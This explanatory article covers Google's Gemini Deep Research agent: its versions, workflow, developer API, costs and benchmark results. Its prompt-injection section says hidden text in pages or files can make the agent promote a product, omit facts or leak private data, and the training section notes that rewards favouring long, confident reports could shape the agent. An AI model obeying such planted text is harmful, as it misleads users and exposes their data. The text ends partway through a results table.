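# Gemini Deep Research: how Google's web research agent works and how reliable its reports are

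## What Gemini Deep Research is and how it developed alongside its rivals

Gemini Deep Research is a feature of Google's Gemini app that takes a question, searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with links to the pages it used. Google launched it for paying subscribers on 11 December 2024 and opened it to free users three months later. Since December 2025, developers have also been able to build it into their own products. OpenAI and Perplexity launched similar tools with nearly the same name in early 2025.

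The launch post, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024), uses the example of a graduate student preparing a presentation on self-driving car sensors, who wants to know how the technologies compare and what is coming next. Gemini responds with a list of research steps that the student can change or approve. Once the student approves the plan, the software searches, picks out what looks useful and starts new searches from what it found, repeating this for a few minutes. It then produces a report, which the student can export to a Google Doc or refine with follow-up questions.

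An ordinary chatbot replies in seconds with a few paragraphs based on its training and perhaps a quick search. A search engine returns a ranked list of links and leaves the reading to the user. Deep Research is slower than either, usually taking five to ten minutes per report, according to Google's help page *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*. A single run can cover up to hundreds of websites, according to Google's product page *Gemini Deep Research*. The user mostly sees what the software kept from those sites, and can miss the conflicting or shoddy pages they would have noticed while working through search results. It therefore matters a great deal whether the report's links support the sentences next to them.

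Google advertises the feature as hours of research in minutes. According to a footnote to the launch post, Google compared the estimated time to read everything Deep Research browses with the average time it takes to generate a report. This comparison is generous to Deep Research because hardly anyone reads every page they open from start to finish, and it leaves out the time a careful user spends checking the report.

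An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as searches, towards a goal, whereas a plain chatbot produces its answer in one go. Citron presented Deep Research as the first agentic feature in Gemini. A research run is one complete task, from the question to the finished report. Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word, and the context window is the number of tokens a model can consider at once. According to Google's *Release Notes* for the app, a window of one million tokens holds about 1,500 pages of text, and the 32,000-token window that free users had in early 2025 holds about 50. A research run can involve hundreds of pages, so Google promoted the million-token window from launch.

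### Models and access, 2024 to 2026

Google previewed Deep Research at its Made by Google event in August 2024 under the name Research with Gemini. When the product came out in December, the picture in Android Authority's *Gemini's latest tool promises to turn hours of research into mere minutes* (2024) still had that name on it.

The first version worked only in English and in a web browser, for subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the app's paid tier. They selected it from the model menu as "Gemini 1.5 Pro with Deep Research". Deep Research came to the phone app some time later, again for subscribers, as Google announced in *Now you can use Deep Research in Gemini on the go*.

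The bigger change came on 13 March 2025, when Google replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental model trained to break a prompt into steps before answering, and let everybody try Deep Research without paying. 9to5Google's *Gemini Deep Research and Gems go free, 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental upgraded* reported that the tool by then worked in more than 45 languages and displayed some of the model's reasoning while it browsed. According to Google, the Flash model used computing power more efficiently, which allowed the company to offer Deep Research to far more people. When Google later published exact limits, free users could run five reports a month, according to 9to5Google's *Google details Gemini's daily prompt and image gen/edit usage limits*.

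In April 2025, Google let paying subscribers run their reports on a better model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, while free users stayed on 2.0 Flash Thinking (Kumari, 2025, *Google integrates Gemini 2.5 Pro AI model into Deep Research mode*). Google's announcement, *Deep Research is now available on Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental*, also claimed that raters preferred its reports to those of other leading providers by more than two to one, the boldest comparison Google had made so far. The chart beside the claim compares Gemini only with OpenAI's product. The post doesn't give the number of raters, the questions used or what the raters had to judge. People can also prefer a report because it is longer or better laid out, so the figure is weak evidence about accuracy.

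That spring Google also moved Deep Research from the model menu to its own button beside the text box. Li, in *Gemini app moves Deep Research, adds Copy Canvas, & more*, sensibly concluded that Deep Research is a capability of the app rather than a model. Google can change the underlying model without moving the button, and it has done so repeatedly.

From 20 May 2025 users could upload their own files and images as sources, and free users moved up to Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the same day Google renamed Gemini Advanced as Google AI Pro and added a more expensive plan, AI Ultra. On 5 November 2025, Google's *Gemini Deep Research can now connect to your Gmail, Docs, Drive* (2025) announced that the agent could draw on a user's email, stored documents and chat messages. Google made this available to all users, first on desktop. A company could now ask for a report on a competitor that used the company's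 own strategy papers and spreadsheets as well as public web pages. Users can also untick Google Search to confine a run to private material.

Gemini 3 reached the app on 18 November 2025, and Google now says on its product page that the model improves Deep Research at every stage. On 11 December 2025, a year to the day after the original launch, Google released a Deep Research agent to outside developers through its new Interactions API, a programming interface for starting and monitoring research runs. Google described this agent as "significantly more powerful" and promised it to ordinary users "soon", according to 9to5Google's *Upgraded Deep Research coming to Gemini app, agent now available for devs*. The upgrade's arrival in the app is hard to date because Google's release notes, which run to the end of July 2026, don't mention it.

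On 21 April 2026, Google released two new agents for developers, the faster and cheaper Deep Research and the slower, more thorough Deep Research Max. Both run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Deep Research replaced the December preview, according to The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents*. The release added no new option to the Gemini app. But in its announcement, *Deep Research Max*, Google told developers they were getting the same research infrastructure that serves the Gemini app, its note-taking tool NotebookLM, Google Search and Google Finance. The app and the developer product had apparently converged by then, at least in their infrastructure.

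How much research a person can do with Deep Research depends on their plan. In April 2026 Google allowed five reports a month without a subscription, 12 a day on AI Plus, 20 a day on AI Pro and 120 a day on AI Ultra. On 17 May it began to limit computation instead, so subscribers can no longer tell exactly how many reports their plan includes. Each user now has an allowance that refreshes every five hours until they reach a weekly cap. How quickly they use it depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features involved and the length of the chat. AI Plus doubles the standard allowance, AI Pro quadruples it, and AI Ultra gives either five or twenty times as much as Pro. Google lists Deep Research among the features that use up the allowance faster.

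### Which model writes the reports in December 2026

The Gemini 4 models began to arrive in the app on 13 October 2026, when Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026) announced the first for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers. Three more came out in November. A Google post reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*, a feed of software announcements, lists who could use which model by early December. Everyone had Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the fast model. Pro and Ultra subscribers also had Gemini 4 Neon, and only Ultra subscribers had Gemini 4 Carbon, the strongest.

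In that post Google lists where people can try each model, and Deep Research is not on the list. The latest model Google names on the Deep Research product page is Gemini 3. App users may be getting Gemini 4 anyway, though Google has not confirmed this. In January 2026 Google tied the quality of a report to the model a user selects. Everyone could run Deep Research with the Thinking option, and subscribers could choose Pro. If that arrangement still holds, a subscriber who selects a Gemini 4 model probably gets a report written by it.

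The record is clearer for developers. On 8 October 2026 Google announced that it would shut down the December 2025 agent on 23 October, and it directed remaining users to the two April agents, which run on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's later notices to developers up to 3 December, includes several Gemini 4 models but no new Deep Research agent, so developers appear to be using an agent one model generation behind the rest of Google's range. There is no sign that Google is winding the product down. On 16 November Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed the Deep Research agent among those that customers can schedule to run later.

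In two years, the name Gemini Deep Research has covered products running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash Thinking, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3, and free and paying users have often been on different models in the same week. A test of the reports' quality therefore means little unless it states the month of the test and the plan the testers used.

### The rivals and the claim to priority

OpenAI released its version, called deep research, on 2 February 2025. Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine, followed with Perplexity Deep Research on 14 February. The three products looked much alike to users, who asked a question, waited, and got a long report with links.

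They differed in price. OpenAI first offered its version to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month and got 100 queries a month, and told them to expect each run to take five to thirty minutes. Google's subscribers paid about a tenth as much for the plan now called AI Pro, which costs $19.99 a month. Perplexity gave everyone a few free runs a day and its subscribers many more.

Google stopped charging for Gemini Deep Research in March 2025, four weeks after Perplexity began offering free runs of its own tool. OpenAI's free users got a lighter version of its tool in late April. Engadget's *Google's Gemini Deep Research is now available to everyone* credited Google with opening the tool to all users before competitors like OpenAI, which was true of OpenAI but not of Perplexity.

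Google's product page says the company "pioneered the Deep Research product category" in December 2024. The dates partly support this claim. Google's product was on sale more than seven weeks before OpenAI's and nine weeks before Perplexity's, and both companies released very similar products under the same name. Engadget more cautiously called Google "one of the first".

The method is older than any of the three. In December 2021 OpenAI researchers described WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that searched the web through a text-only browser and answered questions with references to the pages it had used. In February 2024 a Stanford group presented STORM, a system that researches a topic online, drafts an outline and then writes a Wikipedia-style article with citations. STORM already had most of the steps in the product that Google would sell ten months later. Both were research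 projects, and neither reached an audience close to the Gemini app's. Google's claim holds if "category" means a mass-market product that plans, searches and reports under this name, but WebGPT had automated web research with citations about three years earlier.

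## How a research run goes from question to report

Suppose the student from Google's launch example asks Gemini to compare the main sensors for self-driving cars and explain which new designs are coming. Google never published the plan or the report, so their details here are illustrative.

### From question to plan

The student selects Deep Research from the Tools menu, attaches any files, chooses the sources and submits the question. Gemini first returns a research plan. The plan might cover how cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) work, what each costs, how well each works in fog, which carmakers use each one, and what manufacturers are developing. The student can click Edit plan or type a change into the chat, such as asking to skip the history and add prices.

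Gemini Deep Research shows the user a draft plan before it starts researching, a choice the product's two leads explained in Latent Space's podcast interview *The Inventors of Deep Research* (2025). Someone who types "tell me about batteries" might want to know about one kind of battery chemistry or about the latest inventions, and the agent could spend several minutes researching the wrong one. A human assistant would ask questions first. The team decided to show a draft plan because people new to a subject often don't know what to ask for, and the plan tells them a little about it.

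In early tests nobody edited the research plan, so the team added a button to draw attention to the option. Most users still pressed start without editing it, though the team's top tip for better reports was to edit the plan.

### Searching, stopping and writing

Once the student clicks Start research, the plan becomes what the team called a contract. The model works out which sub-questions it can pursue at the same time and which depend on earlier answers. For example, it can look up how radar works while it looks up how lidar works, but it has to find out what the new lidar designs are before it can compare their prices.

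In early 2025 the agent mainly used two tools, one to search the web and one to open a page and read further into it. According to the team, the first searches usually cover every part of the plan broadly. The model then reads the results and chooses its next searches, going deeper where a page is incomplete or sources disagree. The podcast demonstration used a question about how milk and meat regulations differ between the United States and Europe. If one search finds the European rules on additives, the obvious next search is for the American rules on them.

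In a conference talk, *How Deep Research Works*, the same two leads, Sridhar and Selvan (2025), gave two more examples. In the first, a user asked about winning an athletic scholarship for shot put. The agent had found the qualifying standards for the top division of American college sport but still needed those for the other two. In the second, a user wanted the best roller coaster for children, and a search returned a top ten list that didn't mention children, so that page alone would not have answered the question. Each round of the loop produces more text and a new list of gaps, and both feed into the next round. Users can follow along in a panel that shows what the model has learned and what it intends to do next.

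The loop ends when the model judges that it has enough information. Google has not published a more exact rule. The team built a version that took 15 minutes but first released one that took five, because they expected people to give up on anything slower. Selvan joked at the conference that the agent had to finish in five minutes because Google didn't have the chips for more.

They had misjudged their users, many of whom took a long wait as a sign of hard work. Latent Space pointed out that this gives companies a perverse incentive to make research agents slow. Some users pushed the count of websites into the thousands to see how high it would go. A student who sees that the agent visited 200 sites learns very little about the report's quality, since many of those sites may have been irrelevant.

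The model then compares the material, looks for themes and contradictions, makes an outline and writes a draft. It criticises and revises the draft, more than once according to Google. The student gets a report that can be thousands of words long, perhaps with a section on each sensor and a comparison at the end. The report lists the sources used for the text and, separately, everything the agent read.

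The unused pages remain available for follow-up questions. If the student asks for a detail that the agent has already read, such as the range of a particular radar, the agent can answer quickly. A question about sensors for ships would probably start more research. The student can also ask for a shorter report or an extra section. The model decides which of the three kinds of request it has, and the team admitted that the boundary isn't always clear.

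### Three engineering problems

Planning is the first of three technical problems that Google says it had to solve. At every step, the model has to consider everything it has found, identify what is missing, and weigh a more complete answer against the extra computing and how long the user will wait. It can use extra time to explore new material or to verify what it already has. The team's example of a question that needs careful verification was how rising interest rates have affected middle-class incomes. A search for somewhere to celebrate a birthday can tolerate more error. Ideally the agent would infer the right balance from the question, but the team said in February 2025 that researchers did not yet know how to do this.

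The second problem is that a run makes many calls to models and other services over several minutes, and some are bound to fail. Google built what it calls an asynchronous task manager, which runs the work in the background and keeps a record shared by the planner and the models that carry out the individual tasks. If a search about radar fails, the system can recover without losing what it has learned about lidar. The student can also turn off the computer and get a notification on a phone when the report is ready.

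This protection does not extend to system errors that end the run. According to Google's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent*, a guide for its cloud customers, the agent carries on if the connection drops, and the customer can reconnect. If a system error ends the run, Google tells the customer to refine the question and start a new session.

The third problem is the amount of text, which grows as the user asks follow-up questions. To handle it, Google combines the million-token context window with retrieval, which means fetching stored passages relevant to a question and giving them to the model. Sridhar and Selvan said that the context window holds detailed material from the current and previous tasks, while the system stores selected research notes from older tasks for retrieval.

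Retrieval systems commonly turn the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers and fetch the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. The team found that this works poorly when a question has several conditions. For example, "Which lidar units cost under $1,000 and work in heavy rain?" might match one passage about price and another about rain without finding any unit that meets both. The model avoids this problem with material already in its context window because it can compare all of it directly.

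Google says on its product page that the system can effectively "remember" everything it has learned during a chat, but its own test results give reason for doubt. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58% on MRCR-V2, a test of reasoning over long texts, when the texts had up to 128,000 tokens, but only 16.4% at a million tokens. Later models may do much better, but fitting a page in the context window doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well.

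### What Google has said about training

The first Deep Research ran on a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained further to plan and search reliably. They wanted one planning skill that worked for every subject, because they thought teaching the model each type of question separately would be "nightmarish". They also had to avoid training it so heavily on research tasks that it lost general knowledge. They mentioned data augmentation, which usually means creating variations of existing training examples, but gave no details.

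Haas and Basu Mallick (2025) wrote in *Build with Gemini Deep Research* that Google trained the December 2025 agent with "multi-step reinforcement learning for search". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the multi-step version, the model takes a series of actions, so an early search can earn credit for leading to a useful page three searches later. They also said that Google trained the model specifically to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that models make up. In April 2026, Google said it had also focused on teaching the agent to consult a wide range of sources and weigh conflicting evidence.

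The technical report on Gemini 2.5 has only one short paragraph about Deep Research, which mentions that the agent can prioritise tasks and recognise dead ends. Recognising dead ends matters because an agent that keeps rewording a hopeless search has less time for the rest of the plan. The report also describes how Google trained the Gemini 2.5 models in general, with rewards that software can verify and rewards that another model generates, but it does not explain how Google applied either kind to Deep Research.

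Software can check whether an agent found the right date, but a report has no single correct answer, so the choice of reward matters a great deal. If scoring by a model or a person favored long, confident reports, training would encourage the agent to write them. Google has not published the scoring method, the training questions or the instructions that guide the model during a run, nor has it said how much each part of the training improved the reports.

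The team said they tested new versions on questions sorted by the kind of research they required, from broad surveys of many options, such as summer camps, to deep study of one narrow topic. Human raters judged whether the reports were complete and supported by their sources, among other qualities. Software tracked simpler measures, such as the length of the plan and the number of search steps, and the team investigated sudden changes.

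### Where a run can go wrong

If the student's plan leaves out bad weather, the report may be accurate but miss one of the main reasons for combining several sensors. The agent can still come across the subject while reading, but the student can't rely on that. Most users never change the plan, so the model's original plan usually determines what the report covers.

The sources may also be weak. Citron (2025) wrote in *Meet Deep Research, your new AI research assistant* that the feature relies on Google's search algorithm to find credible sites, but a high-ranking page can still have an outdated price. Some of the best material is also out of reach. The team acknowledged that much of what people need, especially in specialised industries, is in subscriptions or their own documents. Many engineering papers are behind paywalls, while lidar manufacturers' marketing is free to read, so a report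 on sensors could easily lean towards the manufacturers' claims. Google has since let users add private files, and developers can connect paid databases, but connecting a database doesn't help a student without a subscription. In early 2025 the agent also couldn't read images on web pages, so it would have missed a comparison shown only in an image.

Stopping too early is harder for the user to notice because a report with gaps can look finished. One of the podcast's hosts recalled having to tell the agent to keep going after it stopped. Haas and Basu Mallick reported significantly better results in Google's internal tests when the agent could make more searches and take more reasoning steps, so at least on those test questions, it had been stopping while there was still something useful to find. Google later said its December 2025 release had often missed important nuances that the more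 thorough 2026 agent found.

Errors can also enter when the model combines information from different pages. Sridhar and Selvan used the example of a diving course, where one website lists the stages of certification and another gives a dive centre's prices. Neither page gives the total cost, so the model has to calculate it, and a reader who follows either link can confirm only half of the calculation. The model must also determine whether two pages refer to the same thing. It could take the range of one lidar unit and the price of another with a similar name, and report them as a single product.

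Another risk is that the model fills a gap from memory. The team said that a figure from memory might be a hallucination, and that they would be wary of even a correct one without a source. They thought newer reasoning models made it harder to balance memory against searching, because those models can work out more without searching. Self-critique may catch some of these mistakes, but a model reviewing its own draft can easily repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, recommends telling the agent to state when a figure is unavailable instead of estimating it. App users can put the same instruction in their question.

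### Prompt injection and data leakage

Google also warns about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides text in a file or web page in the hope that an AI system will mistake it for instructions. A language model receives the user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it can't always distinguish the user's instructions from the rest. An attacker might use hidden text to make the agent praise a product or ignore a competitor. Google advises users to upload only files from trusted sources.

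That advice doesn't work for the open web, where the agent chooses the pages. Google says that it filters web content but that the agent may still process malicious pages, and it recommends checking the citations to see where the information came from. Checking them can reveal a suspicious site, but it helps less if a hidden instruction caused the agent to leave something out, because the report won't have a citation for the missing information.

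The third risk is that the agent leaks private data. If it can read confidential files and browse the web, it can reveal private details, for instance by including them in a search. An attacker could also try to make it do this through a malicious web page. Google tells its cloud customers to be "extremely cautious" about asking the agent to summarise sensitive internal data while it has access to the public web.

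These warnings appear in Google's guides for developers and businesses, but app users can create the same combination by connecting Gmail or Drive and leaving Google Search on. An inbox is also hard to trust because strangers can send messages to it. Checking the citations afterward can't prevent a leak, because the leak would happen during the run. For sensitive material, it is safer to turn off web access, which both the app and the developer version allow. A malicious file could still distort the report, but the agent would have far fewer ways to send anything out.

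## The developer version: controls, costs and test scores

Companies had no official way to build Gemini Deep Research into their own software until Google opened the Interactions API on 11 December 2025. Haas and Basu Mallick named finance and drug development among the early uses. Financial firms used the agent for the first stages of due diligence, the checks made before investing in a company. Axiom Bio, which builds AI systems to predict whether drugs are toxic, used it to search the biomedical literature.

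Google has disclosed more about the developer version than about the app, including the approximate size and price of a run and scores on several tests.

### Ordering a report from a program

Google designed its older interface for quick exchanges, in which a program sends text and waits for the reply. A research run takes too long for that. According to Google's *Interactions API*, the new interface handles both models and agents and can keep a job running on Google's servers without an open connection to the developer's program.

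Suppose an investment fund's software needs a report on a battery maker. It sends Google a request that contains the question, names the agent and sets it to run in the background. Google immediately returns an identifier for the run. The software then checks repeatedly whether the run has finished, every ten seconds in Google's sample code. When the status changes from "in progress" to "completed", the software collects the report. If the status changes to "failed", it gets an error message.

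Developers can also stream the report as the agent writes it, along with summaries of the agent's reasoning. Google says most runs should finish within 20 minutes and that none can last longer than 60.

The app starts with a plan review, but this step is off by default for developers, so the agent starts researching immediately. A developer who turns on "collaborative planning" gets the plan first and can revise it over several calls before approving it. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches AI research agents powered by Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) says that the agents display a plan before they start work, which is true only with that setting on.

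Most app users never edit the plan, but seeing it gives them a chance to notice that the agent has misunderstood the question. The default removes that chance. If the fund orders 50 reports overnight with a badly worded question, nobody will notice the mistake until morning, after the fund has paid for them.

### The two agents of April 2026

Google released two agents on 21 April 2026, Deep Research and Deep Research Max. The standard Deep Research suits products where a user is waiting for the answer. Max uses more test-time compute, the computation a model does while answering, so it can search, reason and revise for longer. Google suggests running Max overnight so that analysts have due diligence reports by morning.

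The same release added support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an AI agent to outside data sources and tools. Google said it was working with the financial data companies FactSet, S&P Global and PitchBook on MCP servers that would let the companies' customers use paid data in a research run. Developers can't give the agent custom functions, so a fund that wants it to query an in-house database has to set up a remote MCP server.

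The agent can also search a store of the company's documents with a feature called file search. Developers can attach PDFs, spreadsheets, images, audio and video to a question, but Google warns that these attachments raise the cost and may overflow the context window. Charts were also new. The chart setting is on by default, but the agent draws charts only when the question includes a request for them.

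Google has given conflicting information about whether the agent supports structured outputs, which are answers in a fixed format that other software can read directly. Haas and Basu Mallick listed them among the agent's features in December 2025, but Google's current documentation lists them as unsupported. Google may have dropped the feature with the December agent, or the announcement may have been wrong. The documentation is newer, so it is the safer guide for developers. A fund that wants each battery maker's revenue in a database will need a second step, such as asking an ordinary model to extract the figures from the report, which could introduce errors.

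### What a run costs

Google charges for the tokens and searches that a run uses, and the agent decides how many to use. For a typical question, Google estimates that Deep Research makes about 80 searches, reads 250,000 tokens of input and produces 60,000 tokens of output, at a total cost of $1 to $3. Max may make up to about 160 searches, read 900,000 tokens and produce 80,000, at a cost of $3 to $7.

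Google charges $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for its third-generation Pro model. Cached input, text the system has already processed and can reuse, costs a tenth of the normal input price. Searches cost $14 per thousand after the first 5,000 each month. Google expects 50% to 70% of the input to come from the cache, so the calculation below uses 60%.

| Part of the run | Deep Research | Deep Research Max |
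|---|---|---|
| New input | 100,000 tokens, $0.20 | 360,000 tokens, $0.72 |
| Cached input | 150,000 tokens, $0.03 | 540,000 tokens, $0.11 |
| Output | 60,000 tokens, $0.72 | 80,000 tokens, $0.96 |
| Searches | 80 searches, $1.12 | 160 searches, $2.24 |
| **Total** | **$2.07** | **$4.03** |

Both totals fall inside Google's ranges, and searching accounts for more than half of each. Reading is surprisingly cheap, and Max costs only about twice as much as Deep Research while taking in 3.6 times as much text. By Google's rule of thumb, 60,000 output tokens is about 90 pages, far longer than most reports. Much of that is probably the model's reasoning, which Google bills as output.

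The real bill can be higher or lower than the table shows. The free searches cover about 62 standard runs a month if the developer uses them for nothing else, and each of those runs costs about $0.95. Token prices rise when a single prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. If the higher prices applied to a whole run, Deep Research would cost $2.66 and Max $5.34. The table leaves out the fee Google lists for storing cached text.

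Google's configuration table lists no setting that caps searches or spending, so developers learn a report's exact price only after ordering it. Once the free searches run out, about ten standard runs cost as much as a month of the AI Pro subscription ($19.99).

### Three tests and what they measure

Google has mainly used three standard tests to show the agent's progress. One, Humanity's Last Exam, has expert-level academic questions, some with images. A model can answer many of these questions without searching, so the test partly measures its existing knowledge and reasoning ability.

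OpenAI's BrowseComp test depends much more on search. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check, according to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard.

Google made the third test, DeepSearchQA, and released it alongside the December agent. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes 900 tasks in 17 fields. Many of the tasks require a complete list of answers. One task is to list every country that had between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. The agent has to find all the countries that qualify, leave out the rest and decide when to stop looking, since nothing on the web indicates that the list is complete.

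The headline score counts a task only if the agent's list matches the correct one exactly. A second score, called F1, gives partial credit. It combines precision (the share of the agent's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answers that the agent found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If ten countries qualify and the agent lists eight of them plus two that don't, precision, recall and F1 are all 80%, but the headline score for that task is zero.

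The first two rows of the table below come from Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5. A dash marks a missing score.

| Date | Agent and underlying model | Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSearchQA | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Deep Research, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.95% | – | – |
| June 2025 | Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.9% (32.4% with more compute) | – | – |
| December 2025 | Deep Research, Gemini 3 Pro | 46.4% | 66.1% | 59.2% |
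| April 2026 | Deep Research Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 93.3% | 85.9% |

On DeepSearchQA, the share of tasks with a wrong or incomplete answer fell from about 33% to about 7% in four months, which is a large improvement even if the figures are slightly off. Google changed the model and increased the computing in the same release, so it's unclear from the scores how much each contributed.

The tests score answers but don't measure most of what makes a report useful, including whether its links support its claims. Google's only published result on the quality of whole reports compares its April and December agents on an internal test.

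Google's role in DeepSearchQA is another reason for caution. Gupta and colleagues say Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions and AI leaderboards, independently evaluated their main results. But Google owns Kaggle, and the paper lists Kaggle among its affiliations. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the agents' answers matched the correct ones. The tasks are public, so outsiders can at least repeat the test.

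### One answer against eight attempts

The December agent's F1 score on DeepSearchQA was 81.9%, well above its headline score of 66.1%. It often got most of a list right but missed an item or added a wrong one. In about 10% of tasks it found every correct answer but included extras, and in another 10% it found no correct answer.

In one failure, the agent had to find which of several European countries transported the least freight. It identified the right candidates but couldn't find all the figures, so it estimated some and ranked the countries wrongly. A reader would have had trouble spotting the mistake, because most of the work behind the answer was sound.

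Google also tested the agent with several attempts at the same task. On a sample of 200 tasks, it gave a fully correct answer 67.2% of the time with one attempt. With two attempts, at least one answer was fully correct for 74.5% of the tasks, compared with 81.7% for four attempts and 85.7% for eight.

This shows that the agent is inconsistent. On about 18% of the tasks, it could find the right answer but didn't on the first attempt. If someone runs an important question twice and gets two different lists, at least one of them is wrong.

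The eight-attempt score overstates what a user would get, however, because it counts a task as solved if any of the eight answers is right, and the user doesn't know which one that is. Eight standard runs would also cost about $17 at today's prices, and a person or program would still have to compare the results.

Repeated attempts also help little on certain hard tasks, and two matching answers can both be wrong. If the agent had the same 67% chance of solving each task and every attempt were independent, two attempts would solve 89% of the tasks and eight would solve nearly all of them. The real figures are much lower, so the failures must be concentrated in the hard tasks.

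### What the agent adds to its model

A developer could skip the agent and give an ordinary Gemini model a search tool. But on DeepSearchQA, whose tasks need long, thorough searches, the December agent beat Gemini 3 Pro, the model it ran on, by 66.1% to 56.6%.

The agent's advantage nearly disappears on Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 46.4%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scores 37.5% without tools and 45.8% when it can search and run code. The test conditions may have differed, but most of the agent's gain over the model without tools apparently came from having tools. The rise in the agent's scores on this test since 2024 is therefore probably due more to better models than to better research methods.

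Reports conflict on Max's BrowseComp score. The Rundown AI's *Google just released an autonomous research agent that scored 85.9% on BrowseComp* attributed the score to the agent, while SiliconANGLE attributed it to Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. SiliconANGLE may have confused the two. If both reports are right, Max's extra computing did not raise the BrowseComp score above that of the model with ordinary search tools, and a developer with similar questions could save money by using the model instead.

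### How it compares with rivals

In February 2025, OpenAI's deep research scored 26% on Humanity's Last Exam, McKenna (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity’s Last Exam*. Google's product had scored 7.95% two months earlier, and Google caught up in June.

By December 2025 the two leading systems, Google's agent and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, were nearly tied. Google's agent scored 66.1% on DeepSearchQA and GPT-5 Pro scored 65.2%, a difference well within the margin of error of about three points. GPT-5 Pro led on BrowseComp by 59.5% to 59.2%, according to The Decoder's *Google opens updated Deep Research Agent to developers with new API*. Google's agent clearly outscored OpenAI's dedicated research agents, the better of which scored 44.2% on DeepSearchQA, but those ran on older models. Gupta and colleagues thought Google's agent probably cost less than GPT-5 Pro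 for the same work, based on the two companies' prices.

Google's comparison was out of date the day it was published, because OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that same day. Google DeepMind's later table gives GPT-5.2 45.5% on Humanity's Last Exam with search and code, less than a point below the December agent's claimed best result.

The bigger dispute was over Google's April 2026 comparison of Max with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported much higher BrowseComp scores for their models than Google showed.

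| System | BrowseComp score in the launch comparison | Score from the system's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research Max | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.9% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.1% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | not included | 89.3% |

In the launch comparison, Max led GPT-5.4 by 27 points. In each company's own figures, Max leads GPT-5.4 by only about three points and trails GPT-5.4 Pro.

Google apparently ran the rival models through their programming interfaces, without the search tools and other software their makers built around them. It ran Opus 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, although Anthropic said the model did better on this test with reasoning turned off. The Decoder criticised Google's presentation as opaque, though it thought the numbers weren't necessarily wrong. It also noted that Google had tested GPT-5.4 rather than OpenAI's research agent, which ran on GPT-5.2 at the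 time.

The comparison was lopsided because Google tested a finished research agent with extra computing against general models in a setup that suited them badly. In Google DeepMind's own table, Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 53.1% to 51.4% on Humanity's Last Exam with search and code, so it is unlikely to be 41 points worse than Max at finding facts online. Google's figures might be useful to a developer who plans to use the rival models exactly as Google did, but they are a poor guide to which company has the best research tool.

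The makers' own scores have a related problem, since each company chooses the search tools and settings that suit its model. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a paper that proposes a new version of the test, argues that every agent should use the same fixed search system, because otherwise a high score may reflect a better search engine. That would compare the models more fairly, though people buying a complete product also care about its search engine.

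The launch comparison dates from April 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a newer Google model in October, and Google's sample code already uses that model to answer follow-up questions about finished reports. The research agents still run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so developers would do well to try their questions on a newer model with a search tool before paying for Max.

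## How accurate the reports and their citations are

Suppose a Deep Research report gives a lidar unit's range as 250 metres and links to a web page. The reader might want to know whether the figure is true, whether the page gives it, whether the page is a good source, and whether the report omits anything important, such as the unit's range in heavy rain. A report can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, the figure might be correct even though the page never mentions it, or the page might be a brochure with an exaggerated figure.

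Most independent tests focus on citation accuracy, the share of citations whose source supports the sentence next to them. This doesn't measure whether the sources themselves are correct. It is fairly easy to automate, because a language model can read the sentence and the cited page and decide whether they match.

The main citation accuracy figures for Gemini Deep Research date from 2025 and describe versions Google has since replaced. A November 2026 test covers a much newer version, but it scores the overall quality of the evidence instead of counting correct citations.

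### The newest test

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine research agents on 40 questions in Chinese and English. Gemini Deep Research, running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, came eighth.

The researchers prepared 1,099 criteria for the 40 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored each report against some of them and used the rest to compare reports in pairs. A second model looked up claims that could change a verdict. Scores out of 100 for five of the nine systems are below.

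| System | Answering the question | Evidence | Readability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 93.07 | 86.09 | 72.35 | 83.08 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 93.59 | 83.60 | 66.61 | 82.62 |
| Kimi Researcher | 90.88 | 76.55 | 74.52 | 78.86 |
| Claude Research | 86.74 | 69.58 | 45.33 | 66.93 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.25 | 46.11 | 33.42 | 51.22 |

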